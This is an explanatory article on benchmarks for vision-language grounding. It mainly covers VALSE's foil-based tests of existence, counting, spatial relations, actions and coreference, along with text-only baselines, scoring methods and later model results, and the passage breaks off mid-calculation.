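# Benchmarks for language grounding in everyday scenes: what coreference, counting, spatial and temporal tasks show about model understanding

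## How a grounding benchmark on everyday photographs works

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text together and scores or produces text. VLMs caption photographs, answer questions about them and find the picture that fits a description. Grounding means connecting words to the things, relations or events they describe in an image. To ground "the dog behind the car", a model has to link "dog" to a particular animal, "car" to a particular vehicle, and "behind" to their relative positions. Researchers measure grounding with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers and a scoring rule. Many of these benchmarks use ordinary photographs of streets, kitchens and people with their dogs.

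Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, describe an older, narrow sense of "grounding", in which the model has to locate the one thing in the image that the text describes. They prefer a wider sense that also covers questions, instructions and concepts. The wider sense suits everyday scenes better because much of what people say about a picture doesn't refer to a single region, such as that there are three of something or that the rain has just stopped.

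### Why researchers split grounding into task families

A task family is a group of test items meant to measure one skill, such as counting. Reporting a separate score for each family is useful because models with similar overall scores can differ greatly in particular skills. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) filtered 18 existing vision-language benchmarks into one and ran 27 models on it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, averaged 46.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 47.2%. Qwen led by 73.5% to 58.2% on spatial understanding but trailed by 32.7% to 54.9% on expert knowledge. The spatial category itself includes both a test of spatial relations and a counting test.

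Many benchmarks have this problem. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 61.2% of them tested an ability made up of several others. They recommend measuring each component separately, which makes the results easier to interpret.

### Two kinds of model

A contrastive model takes an image and a text and outputs only a similarity score. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the best-known example, CLIP, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One network turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers), another does the same for the text, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which measures how closely their directions match. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N captions, raises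 the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each step involved more than a billion false pairs. They had first tried to make the model predict the exact words of each caption, but gave that up because learning was much slower. Matching images to captions is an easier goal, but it plausibly weakens grounding. Most false captions in a random batch describe a different scene, so a rough match of topic is usually enough to identify the true caption, and training seldom forces the model to tell "a cup left of a plate" from "a plate left of a cup".

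A generative model answers in words. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides the usual design into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes one example, in which the encoder turns the picture into a grid of features and a small network merges each two-by-two block into one token, the unit of input for a language model. The language model then processes these visual tokens along with the question and writes its answer. Qwen3-VL's encoder comes from *SigLIP 2* (2025), a contrastive model newer and stronger than CLIP, so a generative model can contain part of a contrastive one. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes a more recent variant, Qwen3.5, which its developers trained natively on mixed text, image and video tokens. In either design, the language model also retains what it learned from text, including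 the likely answers to common questions.

### Where the photographs come from

Most of the pictures come originally from one collection, Microsoft Common Objects in Context (MSCOCO, or COCO). Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) gathered 328,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr for *Microsoft COCO*. They wanted objects as they appear in daily life, half hidden and off-centre. A search for "dog" mostly returns large, centred dogs, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", and for objects together with types of scene. To help choose the categories, they asked children aged four to eight to name everything they saw around them. The final list has 91 kinds of object that a four-year-old would easily recognise.

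Paid crowd workers then labelled the photographs. Eight workers marked which categories were present in each image, eight more rounds of work located the individual objects, and a single worker outlined each one. This took over 70,000 hours of work and produced 2.5 million outlined objects, an average of 7.7 per photograph. Once workers had outlined ten to fifteen objects of a kind in an image, they marked the rest as a "crowd", so the labels give counting tests exact counts only for small numbers.

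Crowd workers also wrote the captions. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, collected about a million, with at least five for each image. They told the workers to describe the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, use at least eight words, and say nothing about what might have happened before or afterwards. A test that takes its true sentences from these captions will therefore contain little about time, and a chair that no caption mentions may still be in the image.

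Two other collections, Visual Genome and Flickr30k, appear often. *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) uses 108,249 photographs that are in both COCO and a larger image collection, so it adds new labels to COCO photographs but no new scenes. Each image has about 42 short descriptions of regions, 17 question-answer pairs and 18 relationships between objects, such as "jumping over". Flickr30k has 31,783 photographs of its own, mainly of people and animals, each with five English captions. *Flickr30k Entities* (Plummer, Wang and colleagues, 2015) links the phrases in those captions to about 276,000 boxes drawn on the images.

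Many tests reuse the same pictures because labelling them takes so much work. Once every dog in a photograph has an outline, a short program can produce the question "How many dogs are there?" and its answer with almost no extra work. Researchers also add new labels to pictures that already have some. For *Understanding Cross-modal Interactions in V&L Models that Generate Scene Descriptions* (2022), researchers asked workers where some 15,000 COCO photographs with people in them were taken. CV-Bench, a 2024 test of spatial and counting skills, draws partly on COCO, and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) still relies on it. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks in their review reused data from earlier ones.

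The drawback is that model developers also train on these pictures. Qwen3-VL learned to locate objects partly from COCO and from RefCOCO, a set of descriptions of objects in COCO photographs. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that when one training corpus was checked against 62 evaluations, only 0.19% of its documents overlapped. The overlap was concentrated in benchmarks that share image sources with common training sets, most of all the question-answering test VQA v2. A small share of a large corpus can still cover much of a benchmark. *MMBench-Live* (2026) notes that leaked images, as well as leaked text, can raise scores.

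### Four ways to write an item

A benchmark might include a photograph of a man and two dogs beside a parked car. The simplest item is an open question, such as "How many dogs are there?" The model writes an answer and a program compares it with the stored one, usually by exact match, so "a pair" may be marked wrong if the stored answer is "2". Contrastive models can answer such questions only by scoring a supplied list of candidate answers.

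Multiple choice avoids the matching problem by offering fixed options, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Bean and colleagues point out that models can exploit the format and that people rarely ask real questions this way.

The third format pairs a caption with a foil, a copy changed in one word or phrase so that it no longer fits the image. For example, "Two dogs stand beside a car" becomes "Three dogs stand beside a car". Pairwise accuracy is how often a model picks the true caption over the foil. Single-item accuracy is how often it correctly accepts or rejects a caption on its own. The format suits both kinds of model, but a contrastive model returns a number such as 0.31, so single-item scoring requires someone to set the threshold above which a caption counts as true. Some benchmarks also build items in pairs and give credit only when the model gets both right.

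In the last format, the model is given a phrase such as "the dog nearer the car" and must return a box around the object described. Generative models typically write the box out as coordinates. The usual score is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. A score of 0.5 or more normally counts as correct. The baseline method of Plummer and colleagues, which relied partly on a preference for larger objects, ranked the right region first about half the time.

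### Chance, blind baselines and shortcuts

The chance level is the score that random guessing would get, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. For open questions it is close to zero, although a model that answered "2" to every counting question would score much higher.

The blind baseline is the score a model gets when it sees only the text of the items. Yuan and colleagues measured it by giving five models the questions from 18 benchmarks (23,250 items) without the pictures and sampling eight answers to each. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with figures, the models got 51.2% right. Yuan and colleagues then removed every item on which blind accuracy exceeded 50%, or 80% for yes/no items, where guessing gets half right. This removed 40.7% of the pool. They found that models could answer blind when the wording left only one plausible answer or when the answer was general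 knowledge, such as the colour of a banana. A stricter check trains a text-only model on the test's own questions.

Both are shortcuts, regularities that yield the right answer without the skill the item is meant to test. A blind baseline detects only the shortcuts in the text. Pointing at the largest object takes little understanding of the phrase, but a blind baseline doesn't detect this shortcut because using it requires the image.

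How much should a blind baseline lower one's opinion of a score? Suppose a test has 1,000 two-choice items, a text-only model scores 75% and a VLM scores 80%. Some of the text-only model's correct answers are luck. If it truly solves a share *s* of the items and guesses on the rest, then

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.75, so *s* = 0.5.

The text-only model solves 500 of the 1,000 items from the text and guesses 250 of the other 500 correctly. If the VLM solves the same 500, its remaining 300 correct answers come from the other 500, where it is right 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. After the same correction for guessing, 200 of those 300 answers count as luck, which leaves 100 items, a tenth of the test, that the VLM answered from the image.

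The calculation assumes that a model either solves an item for certain or flips a coin, but real models can favor one answer without being certain. If the text made the right answer 75% likely on every item, there would be no solved half to subtract. The calculation also assumes that the VLM solves exactly the items that the text-only model solved. The VLM may contain a better language model, in which case part of its five-point lead comes from text too. Or it may not use the hints in the wording at all, since a VLM that got 600 answers from the image and guessed on the other 400 would also score 80%. The same two scores could therefore mean that the image settles 10% of the items or 60% of them. Running one VLM with and without the pictures and comparing its answers item by item narrows the range. A larger test also narrows it, because with only 200 items each score has a standard error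 of about three points and the gap could be noise. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### From a score to a claim about understanding

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers study traits, such as personality, that they cannot measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two classic signs of it. Scores on different tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). For example, two counting benchmarks should rank models in much the same order, and their rankings should match each other more closely than either matches the ranking from a test of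 left and right. Bean and colleagues reviewed articles on benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

Researchers infer a grounding skill from item scores, then infer "understanding" from that skill. The first inference can fail because scores are too high, which can happen when models answer without the image, use visual shortcuts or have seen leaked test material. Faulty items can make scores too low. Yuan and colleagues found 695 items that none of 12 models ever answered correctly. They checked these items by hand and judged 27.8% of them defective, in some cases because the stored answer was wrong.

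The second step can fail even when the first holds. A model may count well in English, on Flickr photographs of common objects, and badly elsewhere. It may also have each skill separately and still get the whole scene wrong. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, ICML 2026) states that current perception benchmarks "do not reliably reflect genuine perceptual capability". In its test, a model describes a crowded image and scores zero if it misses any of the essential facts, about four per image. The best model scored 70.07%, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 12.59%. Models often got individual facts right but failed on the full set.

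Part of that failure is arithmetic, since a model that gets each fact right 90% of the time, independently, gets all four right only 66% of the time. The result still matters, because a model can score 90% on each of several narrow tests, which sounds like understanding, and make a mistake on about a third of pictures. The ranking calls for some caution, because the two leading models belong to families whose earlier members helped draft the reference descriptions.

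## VALSE: grounding split into six linguistic tests

Ravi Shekhar and colleagues published an early foil-based test, *FOIL it!*, in 2017. They replaced one noun in the caption of a COCO photograph with a related noun that didn't fit the picture, such as "bus" for "car". The test covers only objects, and a model could do well without the image because some words were more common in foils than in true captions. In *VALSE* (2021), Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues kept the format, extended it to other kinds of expression and tried to remove this difference in word frequency.

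VALSE (Vision And Language Structured Evaluation) appeared at a conference in 2022. It has six parts, called pieces, each of which changes one kind of expression. It has no training items, so it measures what a model has learned from other data.

| Piece | Items | True caption | Foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 505 | There are no animals shown. | There are animals shown. |
| Plurality | 851 | A small copper vase with some flowers in it. | A small copper vase with exactly one flower in it. |
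| Counting | 2,459 | There are four zebras. | There are six zebras. |
| Spatial relations | 535 | A cat plays with a pocket knife on a table. | A cat plays with a pocket knife underneath a table. |
| Actions | 1,597 | A man shouts at a woman. | A woman shouts at a man. |
| Coreference | 812 | Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? No. | Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? Yes. |

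The actions test combines two sets of items. In 648 items, the foil changes the verb ("climbs the stairs" becomes "descends the stairs"), and in 949 it swaps the two participants. These add up to 1,597, though the paper's overview gives 1,633. The coreference items end in a yes/no question containing a pronoun, and the foil reverses the answer.

### How a caption becomes a foil

The true sentences come from existing collections. For existence and counting, Parcalabescu and colleagues took "how many" questions from Visual7W, a question-answering dataset on COCO photographs, and turned each question and its answer into a statement. The sentences for plurality and spatial relations come from COCO captions. For actions, a program wrote short sentences from the labels in SWiG, a set of photographs annotated with the action and who does what to whom.

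A program then changes one phrase. For counting, it replaces one number with another, and for existence, it adds or removes "no". For plurality, replacing "some flowers" with "a flower" would leave the caption true, since a vase with some flowers in it also has a flower in it, so the foil says "exactly one flower" instead. But if only foils contained "exactly one", a model could spot them by that phrase. The researchers therefore put such phrases into the true captions too, and started half of the candidate items from a singular caption and half from a plural one.

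This follows a general rule that a word should be about as frequent in the true captions as in the foils. For spatial relations, the researchers tried to pair each item with its reverse, such as a foil that changed "on" to "under" with one that changed "under" to "on". The remaining imbalance, on a scale from 0 (identical word frequencies) to 1 (no overlap), was 0.11 for spatial relations and 0.77 for plurality. Around 700 different phrases change across the plurality items, so most of them occur too rarely to balance.

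A foil can be implausible even when frequencies are equal, so a language model generates the replacement where a random swap would often produce nonsense. For prepositions, SpanBERT, a model that fills gaps of several words, fills in the blanked-out preposition with one to three words. The program keeps the best prediction that also occurs as a preposition in other captions. BERT, a related model, generates the replacement verbs, which must be among SWiG's 504 verbs and can't be synonyms, broader terms or narrower terms for the original.

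Foils for plurality and spatial relations then go through two automatic filters. The first scores grammar and discards foils below 0.8. The second is an inference model that labels each foil as following from the true caption, contradicting it, or neither. If the caption is "A mother scolds her son", then "A mother talks to her son" follows, so it is also true of the photograph and useless as a foil. "A mother camps with her son" might or might not be true. "A mother encourages her son" contradicts the caption, and the researchers kept only contradictory foils like this one. They had planned to filter action foils the same way, but a manual check found that up to 97.1% of the model's "follows" labels for them were wrong, so the filter would have discarded many good foils.

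Finally, three crowd workers judged each item. They saw the photograph and both sentences, without knowing which was the foil, and chose one of five answers: only the first sentence fits, only the second fits, both fit, neither fits, or "I cannot tell". VALSE kept an item if at least two of the three answered that only the true caption fits.

### What the workers' answers imply about a human ceiling

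Of 8,782 candidate items, 87.7% passed, or 86.9% without the 1,000 items from FOIL it! that the researchers added for comparison. All three workers picked the true caption on 73.6% of the items that passed. The researchers also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It averaged 0.42 on the items that passed, ranging from 0.23 for spatial relations to 0.64 for existence.

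The alpha of 0.42 measures how much the workers agreed with each other, so it doesn't show that people can barely do the task. The workers had five options where a model has two, and some of them judged fewer than five items, which makes the statistic unstable. Parcalabescu and colleagues warn against reading it as a human ceiling.

The vote counts allow a rough estimate. On 73.6% of the surviving items all three workers were right, and on the other 26.4% exactly two were. The average single judgement was therefore right

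0.736 + 0.264 × 2/3 = 0.912,

or about 91% of the time. For spatial relations, where only 321 of the 535 items were unanimous, the same sum gives 87%. Two things inflate these figures: the researchers had already removed the items on which most workers failed, and they had hired only workers who preferred the true caption at least 70% of the time in a trial. The five options pull the other way, since a worker who answered "both" might have chosen correctly if forced to pick one. The human score on VALSE is probably near 90%, but nobody can say from these data whether a model at 89% is slightly below people or slightly above them.

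### Three sets for counting

Small numbers are much more common than large ones in descriptions of photographs, so a model could do fairly well on a poorly designed counting test by favoring "two" over "seven". VALSE splits its counting items into three sets to detect this bias.

In the balanced set (868 items), each number occurs about equally often in true captions and in foils, and a cap stops any one number from dominating, so a model gains nothing by preferring common numbers. The small-numbers set (900 items) uses only the numbers 0 to 3 in both captions and foils. These numbers appear often in training data, so unfamiliar words can't explain a low score. In the adversarial set (691 items), the true number is always 4 or more and the foil is always 0 to 3, so a model that just prefers small numbers gets every item wrong.

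In the adversarial set, the true number is always the larger one, so a model that always chose the larger number would score 100% without counting. A high adversarial score is weak evidence that a model can count unless its balanced score is also high.

### The first scores

Parcalabescu and colleagues tested CLIP and four models of an older type, which take the image and the sentence together as input and predict whether they match. The strongest was ViLBERT 12-in-1, a version of ViLBERT further trained on twelve vision-language tasks. As a blind baseline, they used GPT-1 and GPT-2, early language models that were given the sentences without the photographs. For each item, they took the sentence that the language model rated more probable. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, where chance is 50.

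| Set | GPT-1 (text only) | GPT-2 (text only) | CLIP | ViLBERT 12-in-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 61.8 | 58.0 | 66.9 | 95.6 |
| Plurality | 53.1 | 51.9 | 56.2 | 72.4 |
| Counting, balanced | 51.2 | 51.6 | 62.1 | 76.7 |
| Counting, small numbers | 48.7 | 49.8 | 62.5 | 80.2 |
| Counting, adversarial | 69.5 | 45.3 | 57.5 | 77.3 |
| Spatial relations | 77.2 | 75.0 | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| Actions, verb changed | 65.4 | 66.8 | 75.6 | 65.9 |
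| Actions, participants swapped | 72.2 | 76.9 | 68.6 | 58.9 |
| FOIL it! | 77.5 | 80.7 | 88.8 | 86.9 |

ViLBERT 12-in-1 averaged 75.1% across all sets, including coreference and FOIL it!, followed by CLIP at 64.0%, ViLBERT at 63.7%, LXMERT at 59.6% and VisualBERT at 46.4%. The two text-only models averaged about 60%, slightly more than LXMERT, which also received the photographs.

The best model almost solved the existence test, and its score on FOIL it! was nearly as high. Both tests mainly require a model to detect whether a named object is in the picture. Scores were lower on items about how many objects there are, how they are arranged, or which of them is acting on which. ViLBERT 12-in-1 may have had an advantage on existence and counting, because its extra training included answering questions about images and the researchers had made these items from questions.

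The three counting sets worked as intended on LXMERT, which scored 69.2% on small numbers, 62.2% on the balanced set and 42.6% on the adversarial set. A model with no preference for particular numbers wouldn't score below chance on the adversarial set. ViLBERT did better on the adversarial set (73.7%) than on the balanced set (58.6%), and so did GPT-1, which had no image to count from. A preference for larger numbers would explain both results. ViLBERT 12-in-1 scored well above chance and about the same on all three sets, as a model that really counts should. VisualBERT's three scores were even closer together, but only because it scored at or just below chance on each set.

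### Why a text-only model won on spatial relations

GPT-1 picked the right preposition 77.2% of the time without the images, compared with 67.7% for the best vision-language model. Despite the balancing and filtering, the wording alone was enough to determine more than half of the answers in this piece, by the correction for guessing used earlier (*s* = 2 × 0.772 − 1 = 0.54).

Some items can be answered without the picture. In one, the caption describes an airplane "letting off" white smoke, and the foil changes this to "letting in". In another, a baby elephant walks under a larger elephant in the caption and on it in the foil. The balancing step made "on" and "under" about equally common overall, but it didn't control how well each preposition fits its own sentence, and that fit gives the answer away.

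The filters may have made the problem worse. The most natural substitute for a preposition often leaves the sentence true, as when "on" becomes "on top of". The inference filter rightly removes such foils, leaving the less natural ones. Another difficulty, which no filter removes entirely, is that people photograph ordinary arrangements more often than odd ones. A program that changes a true caption will therefore usually make it describe something rarer, and language models are good at detecting that.

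The test that swaps participants has the same problem. GPT-2 scored 76.9% on it, helped by foils such as "A prize unveils people", while ViLBERT 12-in-1 scored 58.9%. Parcalabescu and colleagues acknowledge the bias and propose the text-only scores as a baseline that vision-language models should beat.

The vision-language models of 2021 did badly on these items because they neither grounded the prepositions nor used the hint in the wording. That hint matters more for later models. A generative model contains a language model far stronger than GPT-1, so it could reach 77% on spatial relations without using the image, and a reader who saw only the score might mistake this for progress in vision.

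### Choosing between two captions and judging one

All the scores so far are pairwise. Write *φ*(photo, sentence) for the score that a model gives to a photograph and a sentence together. An item counts as correct if *φ*(photo, caption) is higher than *φ*(photo, foil), however small the gap. For single-item scoring, where the model judges each sentence alone, VALSE reports two rates. Caption precision is the share of true captions that the model accepts, and foil precision is the share of foils that it rejects. (The names are unfortunate, since most statisticians would call both of these recall.) Half the sentences are true, so

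single-item accuracy = (caption precision + foil precision) / 2.

The two methods can give very different results for one model. Suppose a model scores the caption of one photograph at 0.31 and its foil at 0.29, and the caption of a second photograph at 0.22 and its foil at 0.20. Pairwise accuracy is 100%, but a single threshold can classify at most three of the four sentences correctly, because the first foil scores higher than the second caption.

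VALSE's third measure, the area under the ROC curve, helps explain why single-item accuracy is lower than pairwise accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen caption outscores a randomly chosen foil, which may belong to a different photograph. ViLBERT 12-in-1 had a pairwise accuracy of 75.1%, an area of 69.2% and a single-item accuracy of 63.2%. The area is lower than pairwise accuracy because scores for different photographs aren't fully comparable. Even the best single threshold normally gives an accuracy below the area, so the further drop to 63.2% doesn't show that the model's threshold was badly placed. If the scores of captions and foils follow bell curves of equal width, an area of 69% allows an accuracy of about 64% at most. VisualBERT had the most extreme threshold, accepting 0.3% of the true captions.

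Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, repeated the test with four small generative models. For pairwise scoring, they showed the model both sentences and had it choose one. For single-item scoring, they showed it one sentence and asked whether that sentence matched the image. The figures are average percentages over all sets, including FOIL it! and coreference.

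| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Single-item accuracy | Caption precision | Foil precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 83 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 85 | 56 | 17 | 94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 79 | 59 | 71 | 47 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 88 | 76 | 77 | 74 |

BakLLaVA rejected every sentence. On 100 items, with 100 true captions and 100 foils, it got all the foils right and all the captions wrong, for an average of (0 + 100) / 2 = 50%. A program that always answered "no" would get the same score. The model's foil precision of 100% would make it look perfect if reported alone.

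Yet when BakLLaVA had to choose between the two sentences, it was right 83% of the time. Part of this may come from wording, since a model that sees both sentences can pick the more natural one. On spatial relations it scored 84%, not far above the 77% of the text-only GPT-1. But wording can't explain its 92% on existence, where the blind models scored about 60%, so it must have used the photographs there. The model therefore had the information it needed to reject "There are no animals shown", but its yes/no answers reflect a bias toward answering no, and it would have rejected the sentence whatever the photograph contained.

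A model's tendency to accept or reject captions can vary from one part of the benchmark to the next. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna accepted 99% of the true captions about spatial relations but rejected only 4% of the foils. On balanced counting it did the reverse, accepting only 26% of the true captions and rejecting 91% of the foils. Even mPLUG-Owl3, the newest of the four models and the one with the least bias either way, accepted three quarters of the spatial foils. On adversarial counting it chose the right number 89% of the time when shown both the true caption and the foil, but it accepted only 35% of the true captions when shown them alone. This would be consistent with a rough sense of quantity, enough to tell that there are more than three horses but not to confirm that there are eight.

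Single-item accuracy is closer to how people use these models, since a user who asks whether a caption is right seldom supplies a wrong one for comparison. Pairwise accuracy better shows whether a model has learned a distinction at all, but comparing it across model types requires care. CLIP scores each sentence separately, while a generative model can compare the two, so BakLLaVA's 83% and CLIP's 64% don't measure quite the same thing.

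A larger test from the same year supports the harsher assessment. In *Evaluating Linguistic Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs in the Lens of Few-Shot Learning*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2024) asked 14 generative models yes/no questions about single sentences. The best, a 26-billion-parameter InternVL model, averaged 77.4%. It scored 96.2% on existence but only 61.3% on spatial relations, which was the highest score any of the 14 achieved on that test without examples. The worst model averaged 17.2%, far below chance, because it often gave irrelevant output instead of answering yes or no.

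When Dogan and colleagues put eight solved items in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, the average score of the model Idefics-9B rose from 45.2% to 80.6%, and its score on spatial relations rose from 53.8% to 83.6%. They picked examples that resembled the item in question, which may have taught the model what VALSE's foils look like as well as how to answer. Even so, a gain of 35 points without any retraining shows that the low starting score was partly a failure to handle the question format.

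### MM-SHAP: dividing a prediction between image and text

Accuracy can't show directly how much a model relied on the photograph. In 2023, Parcalabescu and Frank introduced MM-SHAP, which measures this reliance in models that output a match score. In the 2024 paper, they extended it to models that write text.

It relies on Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the input tokens, meaning pieces of text and patches of the image, and the winnings are the probability that the model gives to its answer. To find the contribution of token *j*, one hides some of the other tokens, notes the probability, reveals *j* and notes how much the probability changes. The Shapley value *φ*(*j*) is the weighted average of this change over every possible set *S* of other tokens:

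*φ*(*j*) = Σ *w*(*S*) · [*p*(*S* with *j*) − *p*(*S*)], where *w*(*S*) = |*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*!

*N* is the number of tokens, and the weights make every order of revealing them count equally. If the answer is longer than one token, the method computes these values for each output token, rescales them so that they are comparable, and averages them. It then adds up the absolute values separately for text and image:

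text share = Σ over text |*φ*(*j*)| / (Σ over text |*φ*(*j*)| + Σ over image |*φ*(*j*)|)

If the text tokens add up to 0.45 and the image patches to 0.05, the text share is 90%. An image with more patches would count for more, so the researchers cut it into about as many patches as there are text tokens.

All four generative models relied heavily on text. On VQA, a standard test of questions about photographs, the text share was 85% for mPLUG-Owl3, 87% for BakLLaVA, 89% for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna and 97% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. The older models were generally more balanced, though some favoured either text or images. When the generative models explained their answers, the text share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points, so they relied on the photograph more when explaining an answer than when giving it.

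MM-SHAP's text share includes the question and the instructions, without which the model has nothing to answer, so a text share of 90% does not mean that a model gets 90% of its answers without using the image. Because the measure uses absolute values, a token that pushes against the answer counts as much as one that supports it. BakLLaVA's 92% on existence shows that a small image share can be enough to determine an answer. MM-SHAP is more useful for comparing models on the same prompts than for measuring how far a model ignores the image, and even the comparison is approximate, because Parcalabescu and Frank computed most values on samples of 100 items per dataset.

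### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Contrastive models have improved slowly. In *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP further on about two million captions that a language model had altered by shuffling or replacing words. This raised its VALSE average from 65.3% to 74.1%, the best of the CLIP variants they compared but below the 75.1% that ViLBERT 12-in-1 scored in the original VALSE paper without such training. On spatial relations the new model reached 75.3%, still below text-only GPT-1.

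Training on foils doesn't always carry over to foils of another kind. *HNC* (2026) reports that after training on FOIL it!, ViLBERT and VisualBERT both stayed within a point of 50% in single-item accuracy. Training on a wider range of altered captions brought them to 53.0% and 54.4%. Learning to spot a wrong noun, such as "bus" for a car, evidently teaches these models little about number or position.

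Models that process image and text together do far better. *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) presents a caption-grading model with about 675 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Its pairwise accuracy averaged 89.2% on all of VALSE except coreference, against 64% to 66% for two versions of CLIP. It scored 96.2% on existence, 86.7% on spatial relations and between 83% and 89% on the counting sets. Its training included many altered captions of the kinds VALSE uses, but a version without that stage still averaged 87.1%, so training on foils explains little of the result. VQAScore, which asks a question-answering model whether the image shows what the caption describes and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, reached 85.6%. This avoids BakLLaVA's problem, because a model that always leans towards "no" can still give the true caption a higher probability of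 "Yes" than the foil.

Corrected for guessing, the *BEiTScore* model's 86.7% corresponds to solving 73% of the spatial items. If 54% can be solved from the wording alone, as the blind baseline suggests, and the model solved all of those that way, it solved the other 19% from the image. If it used no hints in the wording, it solved all 73% from the image. A text-only score for the model would narrow this range, but Gomes and colleagues don't report one.

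They also report 71.4% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, but this figure is somewhat suspect because it includes a score of 51.5% on existence, which is close to chance. A much smaller open model scored 97.0% on the same test in 2024, using the harder single-item method. GPT-4o can surely tell whether a photograph contains animals, so the low score more likely comes from the prompt or from how the researchers interpreted its answers.

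In *FewMMBench*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) tested 26 open generative models with up to 9 billion parameters on 250 items per task, many of them from VALSE. They showed the models both sentences at once. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 91% on plurality with a few examples in the prompt. On actions, several models passed 96% and Idefics3-8B got every item right after eight examples, while the weakest models stayed between 40% and 60%. The best scores were about 77% on counting and about 79% on spatial relations, but those two tasks also include items from other benchmarks, so the figures aren't VALSE scores.

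VALSE still separates contrastive models from those that read image and text together, and weak generative models from good ones, but it barely separates the best models. FOIL it! is saturated, with scores of 98% and 99%, and existence and actions nearly are. On spatial relations, the two top scores in the comparison by Gomes and colleagues are 91.8% and 90.5%. With 535 items, each score has a standard error of over one point, so the gap is too small to rank the two models. Both scores exceed the 87% rate at which the average crowd worker agreed with the label. None of these comparisons includes the strongest general-purpose models of 2026. If those models scored 95%, it would be hard to tell whether they saw more than the annotators or had become better at guessing which sentence a program had altered.

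## Coreference: pronouns in captions and image dialogues

Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same thing. In "A skateboarding man is on a half pipe. Does he wear a helmet?", "a skateboarding man" and "he" corefer. Linguists call each expression a mention. The earlier noun phrase, "a skateboarding man", is the antecedent of the pronoun "he", and all the mentions of one thing form a coreference chain. Resolving coreference means sorting the mentions in a text into chains.

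Readers of plain text work out what a pronoun or noun phrase refers to from grammar, word meaning and general knowledge. A photograph can settle cases that these leave open. *Who are you referring to?* (Goel, Fernando and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a description in which "a person" stands holding cardboard sheets "in her hand", "another woman" sits nearby, and later "the woman is wearing spectacles". Either could be "the woman", and only the picture shows which one is wearing spectacles. A photograph can also supply a referent that the text never mentions, as when someone looks at a picture and asks "Is this outside?"

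### Items from image dialogues

VALSE's coreference items come from VisDial, a collection of dialogues about COCO photographs that Abhishek Das and colleagues published in 2017. One crowd worker saw only a caption and asked questions to imagine the scene, and a second worker, who could see the photograph, answered them. Parcalabescu and colleagues looked for yes/no questions that contained a pronoun. They put the caption before the question, shortened the answer to "yes" or "no", and reversed it to make the foil. The correct answer is "yes" for half the items.

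Changing the pronoun would make a poor foil, although it is the more obvious choice. After "A woman is driving a motorcycle", the question "Is he wearing a helmet?" is incoherent, so a model could reject it without the photograph. "Is the man wearing a helmet?" has the same fault and no longer contains a pronoun. Reversing the answer leaves the pronoun and its antecedent unchanged, but the model must then also handle "yes" and "no" correctly.

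The standard set has 708 items from VisDial's training data. Some models learn from that data, so a clean set adds 104 items from VisDial's validation data. Crowd workers rejected more candidates here than anywhere else in VALSE, keeping 77.3% of the standard candidates and 73.8% of the clean ones. Some questions are matters of opinion, such as whether a hot dog is big. All three workers agreed on 568 of the 812 items kept, which by the earlier estimate puts the average single judgement at about 90%.

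### Scores from 2022 to 2026

The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent for the models of the original paper, where chance is 50.

| Model | Standard (708 items) | Clean (104 items) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (text only) | 45.6 | 45.2 |
| GPT-2 (text only) | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| CLIP | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| LXMERT | 46.8 | 44.2 |
| ViLBERT | 47.2 | 48.1 |
| VisualBERT | 49.5 | 47.6 |
| ViLBERT 12-in-1 | 75.7 | 69.2 |

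Only ViLBERT 12-in-1, with its extra training in answering questions, did clearly better than guessing. Its single-item accuracy was much lower, at 54.4% on the standard set, because it accepted 92.9% of the true texts but rejected only 15.8% of the foils.

Did ViLBERT 12-in-1 do worse on the clean set because those items were new to it? The clean set is too small to tell. With 104 items, the 95% margin of error on a score of 69.2% is

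1.96 × √(0.692 × 0.308 / 104) ≈ 0.089,

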